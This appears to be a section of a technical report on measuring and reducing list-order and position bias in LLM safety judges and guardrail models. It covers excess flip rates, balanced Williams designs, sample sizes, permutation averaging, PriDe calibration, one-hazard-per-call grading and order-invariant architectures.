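excess flip rate = flip rate between two orders − flip rate between repeats of one order

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 messages with the hazards in their usual order. A second run with the same prompt changes 50 verdicts, and a run with the list reversed changes 80. The excess over noise is 8% − 5%, or 3 percentage points. This is a net figure for the whole set, so it doesn't identify which of the 80 changes were due to order.

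A little algebra shows what the excess measures. For one text, let p be the probability of "unsafe" under the usual order and p′ the probability under the new one. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2p′(1 − p′). Subtracting the average of these two baselines leaves

excess = (p − p′)²

If the tester repeats only the usual order, the result is (p′ − p)(1 − 2p) instead. This is zero whenever p is 0.5, however much the new order changes the verdicts, and it can also be negative. Repeating both orders avoids both problems.

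Squaring also makes small shifts almost disappear. If reordering raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.45 to 0.55, and the judge's verdicts follow those probabilities, the excess is only 0.01. A judge that always gives the likelier verdict would flip on that text every time. The same shift in probability therefore looks much larger in a consistent judge than in a noisy one. Testers should also report the change in the share of texts judged unsafe, which would be 10 percentage points for the noisy judge in this example.

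### Comparing like with like

Researchers use "flip rate" for several different quantities. Suppose a judge labels a text safe 80% of the time and unsafe 20% of the time, whatever the order. Two runs disagree 32% of the time. A single run disagrees with the majority label from three other runs 26% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines the flip rate as the share of runs outside the majority, which would be about 20% here. Subtracting one of these figures from another would give an apparent order effect, positive or negative, even though order makes no difference in this example.

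Weng and colleagues may have underestimated the noise in their safety-policy study. They report that rewriting the policy multiplied GPT-5.4-mini's odds of flipping by 2.38. But the flip rates implied by their main results, 7.9% after a rewrite and 6.8% on repetition, give an odds ratio of only 1.18. They would have gotten a ratio of about 2.4 by comparing each baseline run with the majority of the same three runs. When the runs split two to one, that method counts one disagreement in three, while comparing the runs in pairs counts two in three, so the majority method would halve the baseline flip rate.

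Stored answers can also distort the baseline. Ayyagari points out that a provider may save its reply to a prompt and return it when the same prompt comes in again. The repeats would then look too consistent, while the reordered prompt would still get a fresh answer, so the order effect would look larger than it is. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each prompt to prevent this. The tester should add it to every version, so that the string doesn't become another difference between them.

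Equal amounts of noise don't rule out an order effect. In Ayyagari's pilot, Claude Haiku's repeat flip rate was 2.86% with the answers in one order and 2.89% with them swapped. A judge could be equally steady in both orders and still reach opposite verdicts. Ayyagari also found that the same competing model won overall in both orders, but a clear difference in quality between the two models could hide a position bias on close comparisons.

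### How the correction changes a ranking

The next table uses the baselines and excess flip rates that Weng and colleagues measured, averaged over three rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. The uncorrected rate is the baseline plus the excess.

| Judge | Repeat-run baseline | Uncorrected flip rate | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
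| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6 points |

Claude Haiku looks the steadiest of the five before the correction and the second most sensitive after it, because almost none of its flips are noise. GPT-5.4-mini ranks as steadier after the correction than before it. On these averages, Gemini is the least stable judge with or without the correction, although Weng and colleagues write that GPT-5.4-mini would look the most unstable without it. Their description does fit the results for another rewrite, which softened "must not" to "should avoid". GPT-5.4-mini had the highest uncorrected rate there (7.8%), and Gemini had the highest excess (6.1 points).

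Baselines also change over time. When Weng and colleagues repeated their measurements later, Claude Haiku's baseline had risen from 0.7% to 2.3% and Gemini's from 1.1% to 4.8%, possibly because the providers had updated the models. A tester should therefore mix the repeats with the reordered prompts in the same session instead of reusing an old baseline.

A study also needs a rule for counting unreadable answers. Gemini often returned malformed output, and counting every malformed answer as a flip would raise its excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

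Repeating the same prompt shows how much a judge's verdicts vary when nothing changes, but any small edit might change more verdicts than that. Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, and between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 10.5% was 3.7 points above its baseline, more than the 2.7 points from moving the exceptions. An order test should include a trivial edit like this as a second control. Otherwise, a tester might mistake sensitivity to any change in the prompt for an order effect.

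### Reversing what the numbers mean

Kim and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to rubric scores. They reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 stood for excellent and 5 for very poor. A judge that follows the rubric should then give a 1 where it previously gave a 5. To compare the two, they converted each reversed score back:

converted score = 6 − reversed score

The study scored MT-Bench from 1 to 10, so the 6 in the conversion becomes 11. It measured how often the converted score matched the standard one, and how often two runs of the standard prompt matched each other. The excess flip rate is the difference between these two agreement rates.

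On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B's scores matched after reversal 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched 81.9% of the time. When the judges repeated their scoring without reversal, Gemma's scores matched 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4's matched 86.2%. Reversal therefore reduced agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma, about four times the 4.2-point drop for GPT-5.4. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges by agreement after reversal but sixth by this drop.

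The table gives the excess in percentage points for all five benchmarks. RewardBench tests whether a judge's preferences match human ones, including on safety.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
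| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The excess was positive in 34 of the 35 cases, and in 25 it was above 2 points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. MT-Bench's figures aren't comparable with the others, because a ten-point scale leaves more room for disagreement. Some of the small values are uncertain. The interval for GPT-5-mini on JudgeBench, for example, extends to 13.3 points.

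Part of Gemma's large excess may come from its steadiness, since an order effect of the same size flips a steady judge's verdicts more reliably. Kim and colleagues caution that the subtraction doesn't separate the causes of the disagreement.

They also checked whether repeating only the standard prompt had affected the result. On part of SummEval, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer when the prompt was repeated 90.2% of the time with the standard scale and 86.6% with the reversed one. Using the average of the two as the baseline lowered the excess only from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

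This experiment tests whether judges follow the stated meaning of a number, and it doesn't isolate the effect of list order. On four of the five benchmarks, the prompt has no list of levels to reorder, only a note on which end of the scale is good. On BiGGen-Bench, the numbers stay in place and the descriptions move, so the best description goes from the bottom of the list to the top while its number changes from 5 to 1. Either change could affect the score. In the earlier experiments on rubric order, each description kept its number when it moved.

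### Do the codes move with the hazards?

Hazard taxonomies raise the same difficulty. Besides letting each code travel with its hazard or renumbering the list, a tester can leave the hazards in place and exchange only their codes. With three hazards, the versions look like this:

| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual list | S1 Threats | S2 Privacy | S3 Self-Harm |
| Codes travel | S3 Self-Harm | S2 Privacy | S1 Threats |
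| Hazards renumbered | S1 Self-Harm | S2 Privacy | S3 Threats |
| Only codes change | S3 Threats | S2 Privacy | S1 Self-Harm |

The renumbered version most closely matches what happens when an operator edits a policy. But a guardrail model that learned fixed codes in training may make errors on it whatever order the hazards are in.

The second and fourth versions put the codes out of sequence, which could also affect the judge. The tester therefore uses all four versions and averages two position effects: the change from the usual list to travelling codes, and the change from exchanged codes to the renumbered list. The first change puts the codes out of sequence and the second puts them back, so any constant effect of the odd sequence cancels.

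In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering multiple-choice questions about scientific papers chose option D for 22 of 50 questions. D was always last, so this single arrangement couldn't show whether the model favoured the letter or the position. The developers kept the letters in place, moved the option texts between them, and took a majority vote. This can counteract the bias, but it doesn't reveal whether the letter or the position caused it.

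*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) moved options together with their letters, but the effect on bias varied too widely between models to be conclusive. The paper then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured some symbols over others, so giving hazards neutral codes wouldn't guarantee unbiased judgments.

Whether the bias comes more from letters or from position also differs between tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that letters caused most of the bias on exam questions, while *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that position mattered more than letters when models answered legal questions from the options alone.

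### Paired verdicts and blocked tests

An order test should have the judge assess every text under each version of the prompt, then compare the verdicts text by text. If one group of texts gets the usual order and another gets the reverse, differences between the texts themselves can look like an order effect.

Pairing also allows a test of whether the flips favor one direction. Suppose reordering changes 28 verdicts from safe to unsafe and 12 from unsafe to safe. If the flips were only noise, both directions should be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

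Verdicts on the same text are not independent, because the verdict on a borderline text may flip under many orders. Weng and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole texts at random, each with all its verdicts. Drawing the verdicts separately would make the intervals too narrow. For scores, Xu and colleagues used the Friedman test, which also treats each text as one unit.

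### Separating content, leniency and position

These tests can show that position matters, but they don't measure how strongly it pulls compared with the content. Xu and colleagues estimated this with a conditional logit, a statistical model of choices among several options. For text i, the attraction of score level ℓ at position s is

u = γ_iℓ + β_ℓ + α_s

The first term, γ, measures how well the level fits the text. The second, β, is the judge's general tendency to choose that score, or its leniency. The third, α, is the advantage a level gets from its position, which Xu and colleagues call the position prior. The probability of choosing a level is proportional to eᵘ.

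Suppose the last position has an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds over the first. If two levels fit a text equally well, the judge chooses the one in last place 62% of the time. If the level in first place has a lead of 3 because its content fits better, the position advantage lowers its probability of being chosen only from 95% to 92%.

The model needs data from several orders, because leniency and position can't be separated when the list is always in the same order. Separating leniency from content takes a further assumption, because a general preference for 5s has the same effect on the scores as every text deserving a higher score. The position term can be estimated without that assumption, because the text and the levels stay the same when the order changes.

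Leaving out the position term, α, made the fit significantly worse in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, all except GPT-OSS-120B on the HANNA stories. The standard deviation of α across positions ranged from 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. A position with an α 0.72 above the average roughly doubles the odds that the judge will choose the level placed there.

A hazard judge can cite several codes or none, so a separate yes/no model for each hazard suits it better:

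log-odds of citing hazard h = γ_ih + α_s + δ_c

Here δ is the advantage of code c, which the tester can estimate only if codes and positions vary separately. This version still assumes that a position has the same advantage for every text. According to Schwarz and colleagues, when people answer questions, a prominent position helps plausible options and hurts implausible ones. To check for this in a judge, the tester can estimate α separately for texts that contain the hazard and texts that don't.

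### A study with twelve hazards

The following design would test a judge that reads a list of twelve hazards, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and then gives the codes.

**Orders.** Twelve orders are enough to put every hazard at every position once. They can also make every hazard come directly after each of the others exactly once, so that the effect of a position doesn't get mixed up with the effect of one particular neighbour. Statisticians call this a Williams design. The first order is

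1, 12, 2, 11, 3, 10, 4, 9, 5, 8, 6, 7

and each further order adds one to every number, with 12 becoming 1.

Three people label each text before the judge sees it. A text is clear if all three agree and borderline if they don't. For each hazard, the study uses 24 clear and 84 borderline texts, some of which also fit a second hazard, for a total of 1,296 texts. Within each hazard, the tester assigns the twelve orders evenly among the clear texts and evenly among the borderline texts.

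**Runs.** Every text goes through nine runs, in random sequence and within the same few days:

| Version of the prompt | Runs per text |
|---|---|
| Usual order and codes | 2 |
| New order, codes travel with the hazards | 2 |
| New order, hazards renumbered from the top | 2 |
| Usual order, only codes change | 2 |
| Usual order and codes, with an irrelevant version note | 1 |

To estimate the position prior, 144 of the borderline texts also go through each of the other eleven orders once, with each code moving with its item. This brings the total to 13,248 runs.

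The main outcome is the excess flip rate, which is how much more often the safe/unsafe verdict changes between the two orders than between repeats of the same order. To measure it, the tester keeps each hazard's code attached to it when reordering the list, and repeats both orders to set the baseline. The tester also reports the change in the share of unsafe verdicts, changes in the cited hazard, unreadable answers and, if the judge's probabilities are available, the change in the probability of "unsafe". Results for clear and borderline texts should appear separately.

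Weng and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3-point excess over a 5% baseline requires at least 477 texts. Their formula treats the baseline as known, but a real study has to estimate it.

Suppose each text has two runs in the usual order and one in the new order, and the tester compares the first run with each of the others. With only two possible verdicts, these comparisons give different results only when the second and third runs disagree. This leads to a required number of texts of about

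n = (1.96√b + 0.84√(b + d − d²))² / d²

where b is the baseline and d is the excess to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real excess of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For an excess of 3 points:

| Baseline flip rate | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 239 |
| 5% | 506 |
| 10% | 944 |

The study's 288 clear texts would be enough if the baseline is 2%, and its 1,008 borderline texts would be enough if the baseline is 10%. A second run in the new order should make the estimates somewhat more precise than the formula implies. A pilot with about 100 texts would show whether these baseline guesses are reasonable.

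The study would be much weaker for single hazards. With 84 borderline texts and a 10% baseline, it could reliably detect only an excess of about 11 points or more, so a non-significant result for Self-Harm alone would be weak evidence against an order effect. The tester should conclude that order has no important effect only if the whole confidence interval for the excess lies below a limit chosen in advance, such as 3 points.

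## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A tester who finds an order effect can have each text judged under several orders of the list and average the results, which is called permutation averaging. This works with any judge, but each extra order requires another call to the model. Other remedies change the prompt, ask about one hazard at a time, subtract the bias afterwards or alter the model itself. Almost all tests of these remedies used multiple-choice questions or scores for writing, so we don't know how well each would work on a hazard list.

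### How averaging cancels a position effect

Suppose a judge gives each hazard on the list a score for how well it fits a text, and that the score has three parts:

score = content + position effect + noise

In a balanced ordering, every hazard stands at each of the n positions equally often. Its average score is then

average score = content + (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n + average noise

where p₁ is the effect of the first position, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The middle term is the same for every hazard, so it can no longer put one ahead of another.

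For example, suppose the first, second and third positions add 0.6, 0 and −0.3 to a category's score. Threats has a content score of 1.0 and Self-Harm has 1.2. If Threats comes first and Self-Harm last, the judge scores them 1.6 and 0.9, which reverses their ranking. Averaging over orderings that put each category in each position equally often adds 0.1 to both, giving 1.1 and 1.3, which restores the correct ranking.

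### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging across orders can't correct an error that occurs in every order, such as misreading the definition of Self-Harm or judging too strictly.

The effect of position can also depend on a hazard's content, in which case averaging over positions shrinks the effect without removing it. Suppose being listed first adds 1.4 to the score of a hazard that plausibly fits the text, and nothing to the score of one that doesn't. Averaged over 14 positions, the plausible hazard still gains 0.1.

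The choice of orders determines how much carry-over between neighbouring hazards remains in the average. The simplest balanced set of orders is the rotations, made by repeatedly moving the last hazard to the front. With 14 hazards, each one comes directly after the same neighbour in 13 of the 14 orders. If Harassment scores 0.5 higher whenever it directly follows Hate, its average score across the rotations is still 0.46 higher. Adding the 14 reversed rotations halves this to 0.23. In a Williams design, Harassment directly follows Hate in only one of 14 orders, which leaves 0.04. Random shuffles also leave 0.04 on average.

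### Voting or averaging probabilities

For a yes/no verdict, the tester can take a majority vote across the orders or average the probabilities of "unsafe". The two methods can disagree on a borderline text. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 0.50 and three orders give probabilities of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.80. Two of the three verdicts are "safe", so a vote lets the text through, but the average is 0.58, so averaging blocks it.

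Voting counts probabilities of 0.48 and 0.02 as the same answer. Averaging preserves the difference and lets the operator choose another threshold, but an extreme score from a single order can decide the outcome. Averaging also requires the judge's probabilities, which some hosted models don't supply. Zheng and colleagues had to sample 100 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate them. Voting works with any judge but needs an odd number of orders to prevent ties.

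### How many orders are enough?

A 14-hazard list has 87 billion possible orders, and running them all on one text would take about 690 years at a quarter of a second per call. Using only forward and reverse rotations takes 28 calls per text, and a Williams design takes 14.

Xu and colleagues tested whether averaging scores over fewer orders would be enough, using rubrics with five score levels. They measured how much averaging raised the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores, compared with scoring once in the usual order. The table gives each method's gain as a share of the gain from averaging over ten balanced orders.

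| Method | Calls per text | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
| Three different orders | 3 | 70% |
| Five different orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten different orders | 10 | 100% |

These figures are close to what we would expect from simple averaging. Averaging k independent readings reduces the variance of random error to 1/k of its original value. If the gain is roughly proportional to the variance removed, three orders should give (1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/10) = 74% of the gain from ten, and five should give 89%.

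The ten repeats recovered so little because the judges ran at a temperature of zero and gave nearly the same answer each time. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ten varied answers to a single order would help. They might, because an average such as 3.8 carries more information than a whole number. For Qwen3.5-9B, a higher temperature raised the correlation with human scores on the HANNA stories from 0.22 to 0.31 but didn't reduce the model's position bias.

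Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. With ten calls each, their correlations differed by at most 0.015, and the difference was not significant in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Random orders do leave some bias in each text. If position effects have a standard deviation of σ, k random orders leave a typical error of

σ / √k

For Gemma-3-27B, whose position effects had a standard deviation of 0.72 in log-odds, that comes to 0.32 with five orders and 0.23 with ten.

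The next table compares ten balanced orders with ten repeats of the usual one. The second column gives the standard deviation of each judge's position effects, and "n.s." marks gains that were not significant.

| Judge | Position bias | Gain in correlation, HANNA | Gain in correlation, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | 0.021 (n.s.) | 0.018 |
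| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | −0.009 (n.s.) | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.076 | 0.011 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | −0.004 (n.s.) | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging improves agreement with humans only when a judge is strongly biased. The two judges that gained on both datasets, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B, fit this conclusion. But Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest bias and gained less on average than Qwen3.5-9B, which had the second-weakest. The strength of a judge's bias therefore only roughly predicts how much averaging will help. Averaging did not significantly reduce agreement in any of the 12 combinations.

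Shuffling the criteria in a rubric had similar results. Balanced orders did significantly better than the fixed order in 6 of 12 combinations, and random orders stayed within 0.02 of balanced ones. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, where the correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290 with 12 calls per story.

### Changes to the prompt

Adding a sentence that tells the judge to ignore the order would take almost no extra compute, but it doesn't seem to work. Xu and colleagues tested this and four other changes, comparing the strength of the position bias under each with that under the original prompt.

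| Change | Bias relative to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Score levels written as prose, not as a list | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.99 |
| Judge scores again after seeing its own earlier score | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Worked reference points for both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, its bias rose slightly on both sets of questions, from 5.5 to 6.1 and from 3.3 to 3.9.

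The worked reference points removed a third of the bias and needed a longer prompt but no extra calls. The bias was still significant in 11 of 12 combinations. Examples can also introduce bias. One sample 4-point answer shifted a financial judge's scores for unrelated answers. For a hazard list, the equivalent of the reference points would be one clear violation and one clearly permitted text for each hazard, but nobody has tested this as a remedy for order effects.

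Raising the temperature did not change the bias, and Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect from raising reasoning effort. On HANNA, the χ² statistic for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. Measured by Cramér's V, medium effort roughly halved the bias, and high effort reduced it by a little less. This reduction is useful, but it was found for one judge on one dataset.

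### One hazard per call

A list with one entry has no order. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of guardrail models from Google that apply this idea. Each prompt contains the definition of a single harm and asks whether the text violates it. The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No", and the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

ShieldGemma scores each of six harms in a separate call and takes the highest score as the overall score. The order of the harms therefore can't affect the result, and no verdict can influence the next one. ShieldGemma did better than the first Llama Guard on two public benchmarks, but this doesn't show that separate calls are more accurate, because the models also differ in their base model and training data.

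For 14 hazards, this method needs 14 calls per text, as many as a Williams design. The calls can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow much. The total computation still grows because the model has to process the conversation 14 times, although each prompt is shorter without the other hazards.

Separate calls also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If each hazard wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless texts with at least one flag is

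1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13%

Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an operator may still need a higher threshold for each hazard than for the list as a whole.

Judging one hazard at a time also makes it harder for the judge to tell hazards apart. The ShieldGemma paper found that GPT-4, when given single-harm prompts, also labelled 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment. That is acceptable for a service that only blocks texts, but not for one that treats hate speech and harassment differently.

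*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compromises by running a small guardrail model, Shieldstral, ten times on each social media post. Each call contains the full policy but asks about only one of ten harm labels. This keeps the boundaries between labels visible to the model and prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. But because every prompt includes the whole list, its order can still affect the verdicts.

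### The RAND comparison

Separate calls are worthwhile only if they don't make verdicts less accurate. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of grading open-ended answers. One puts the whole rubric in a single call. Another, called list-of-items, asks about each item in its own call and adds up the yes/no answers. The other three have a model rewrite the rubric, break it into weighted sub-criteria, or optimize the prompt.

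The table shows the average distance from expert scores as a percentage of the scoring scale. The biology questions each had 1 to 22 items. In the DNA tasks, the graders assessed records of software agents trying to order a DNA sequence.

| Grader | Biology, one call | Biology, one call per item | DNA tasks, one call | DNA tasks, one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
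| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology questions, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku improved by a large amount, and with just 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. On the DNA tasks, separate calls increased the error for all five models. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, but suggest trying separate calls when the model is small or the list is long, as is often the case with guardrail models.

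The researchers did not test list-of-items on HarmBench, the only safety benchmark in the comparison. Breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria gave errors of 20–39% on that benchmark, compared with 10–15% for the single rubric. But the weights had been tuned on synthetic examples, so the result is weak evidence about asking one question per hazard. The researchers also did not vary the order of the items, so the comparison measures how separate calls affect accuracy, not how much order bias they remove.

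*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that makes one call per criterion by default. It runs the calls in parallel and reuses the stored part of the prompt to reduce the cost. When a criterion has several answer options, the software shuffles them once for each evaluation, much as surveys randomize items for each respondent. A single shuffle adds no calls, but it only spreads the bias evenly across texts, so each text is still subject to whatever bias its order produces.

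When Rao and Callison-Burch turned off shuffling, accuracy on a chatbot benchmark fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4 nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version only once, so these changes may be partly noise.

### Estimating the bias and removing it

Zheng and colleagues model label preference as a factor that multiplies the probability the judge gives to the content. PriDe, the method they built on this model, uses several orders for a small sample of texts and only one for the rest.

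For each text in the sample, the tester rotates the options so that every option appears once with every label. Averaging the logarithm of a label's probability over these orders gives

average log-probability of a label = log(label preference) + constant

The constant is the same for all labels because each label has been paired with the same set of contents. The tester converts these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, then averages those probabilities over the sample. For each remaining text, the tester divides the observed probabilities by the sample averages.

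In the earlier example, a judge with a 0.55 to 0.45 preference for A over B picked the wrong option when the slightly better one was at B. It gave A a probability of 0.53 and B a probability of 0.47. Averaging the log probabilities over both orders recovers the 0.55 to 0.45 preference. Dividing 0.53 by 0.55 and 0.47 by 0.45 then correctly puts B ahead.

If 5% of the texts go through all the rotations, the average number of calls per text is

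0.05 × n + 0.95

PriDe averages 1.15 calls per text for questions with four options and 1.65 for a list of 14. A service that reuses the bias estimate soon gets close to one call per text. Zheng and colleagues found that estimates from 2% of the texts were similar to those from 20%. Across their 20 models, PriDe reduced bias more than full averaging did for the same small number of calls, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong. Most of the answers it changed were low-confidence ones.

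An estimate from one subject also worked on others, though accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues advise re-estimating when the texts are likely to change. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a related method, CalibraEval, which learns a general mapping from observed to unbiased probabilities instead of dividing by a fixed preference. CalibraEval also needs only a small sample without human labels.

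PriDe requires the judge's probabilities and assumes that the preference is unrelated to content. It is also suited to a judge that chooses exactly one label. Llama Guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and neither word corresponds to a position on the list. An operator might adapt PriDe to correct the hazard codes that follow, but PriDe offers no obvious way to correct the verdict itself.

### Models that can't use the order

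Some researchers have changed how a transformer processes a list so that the order of the items cannot affect its output. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced set-based prompting, which gives every item the same starting position number and blocks attention between items. Text after the list can still draw on all the items.

Attention sums contributions from different tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Once the position numbers and the causal mask no longer encode the sequence, the model's output is provably the same for every order. The method needs one call and slightly less computation than usual.

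With set-based prompting, the model loses some information because it can't compare items with each other until after the list. It also wasn't trained on this format. On one set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy with set-based prompting stayed within the range of two ordinary orders for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MMLU, the Llama 2 models did at least about as well as with a typical order, but Llama 3 did only as well as with its worst one. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) found that training a model on prompts in this format significantly improved its accuracy, including on two sets of questions outside the training data.

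*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) goes further and lets tokens within an item draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Egressy and Stühmer proved that the model's output doesn't depend on the order of the items, and they tested the method with five base models of up to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it matched or beat the ordinary models on questions in random order. Training took one to four hours per model and benchmark on a single GPU. Egressy and Stühmer describe the method as having no runtime overhead, but also note that the guarantee requires more precise arithmetic, which slows the model by a constant factor. Without it, rounding errors can make the output depend on order.

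Numbering the items in a hazard taxonomy reintroduces their order, which is a further problem for both methods. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues restored the option numbers, accuracy improved but the guarantee no longer held. An operator would have to drop codes such as S1 and have the judge name the hazards instead. Rules that refer to "the categories above" wouldn't work either. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, so they suit open guardrail models but not judges available only through a company's API.

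### Training on shuffled lists

A developer can instead train a judge on varied lists, as was done for Llama Guard and LPG. This adds work during training but requires no extra model calls afterwards, and the judge can keep its numbered codes. Training this way doesn't guarantee that order effects will disappear, and the tests of LPG-4B changed too many other things at once to show how much the shuffling helped.

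Li and colleagues' timings for LPG show how much processing time is practical for a live filter. They ran each model on one text at a time on an A100 GPU, using GuardSet-X.

| Model | Average time per text |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | 0.22 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 seconds |
| LPG-4B | 0.63 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B | 1.50 seconds |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3.54 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 9.75 seconds |

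The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was more consistent than the direct version when the order of the rules changed, but it took 39 times as long. The direct version could judge a text under all 28 rotations of a 14-hazard list, one after another, and finish almost three seconds before the reasoning version completed a single judgment. Nobody has compared the accuracy of these two approaches, so an operator who can accept a delay of several seconds can't assume that reasoning is the better use of it.

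### A live filter or an offline evaluation

A small judge trained on shuffled lists suits a live filter, which has to classify each message before it reaches the model or the user. The operator can then make extra calls only for uncertain texts. If the first probability falls between 0.2 and 0.8 for 10% of texts, running those under two more orders raises the average to 1.2 calls per text. The two extra calls can run in parallel, so an uncertain text takes about twice as long as the others.

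Rao and Callison-Burch suggest a similar approach, with extra judges for uncertain cases, but have not tested it. It fails when the first order makes the judge confidently wrong, because the text never gets a second look. Order changed answers to multiple-choice questions mostly when models were uncertain, but rewriting safety policies changed verdicts on clear cases almost as often as on ambiguous ones. An operator should therefore measure the excess flip rate on confident verdicts before relying on this approach.

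Permutation averaging is the better choice for offline evaluation, where latency doesn't matter. Five random orders are a reasonable start, with a new set drawn for each text so that the remaining bias doesn't always favour the same hazards. For 10,000 texts at a quarter of a second per call, five orders take about three and a half hours on one GPU. Checking one hazard per call would take up to ten hours for a list of 14, but may be worthwhile if the evaluation reports each hazard separately and the rules don't depend on one another.

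An evaluation meant to predict how a particular live filter will behave should use that filter's fixed order instead of averaging across orders. The filter's users will get whatever bias comes with that order.
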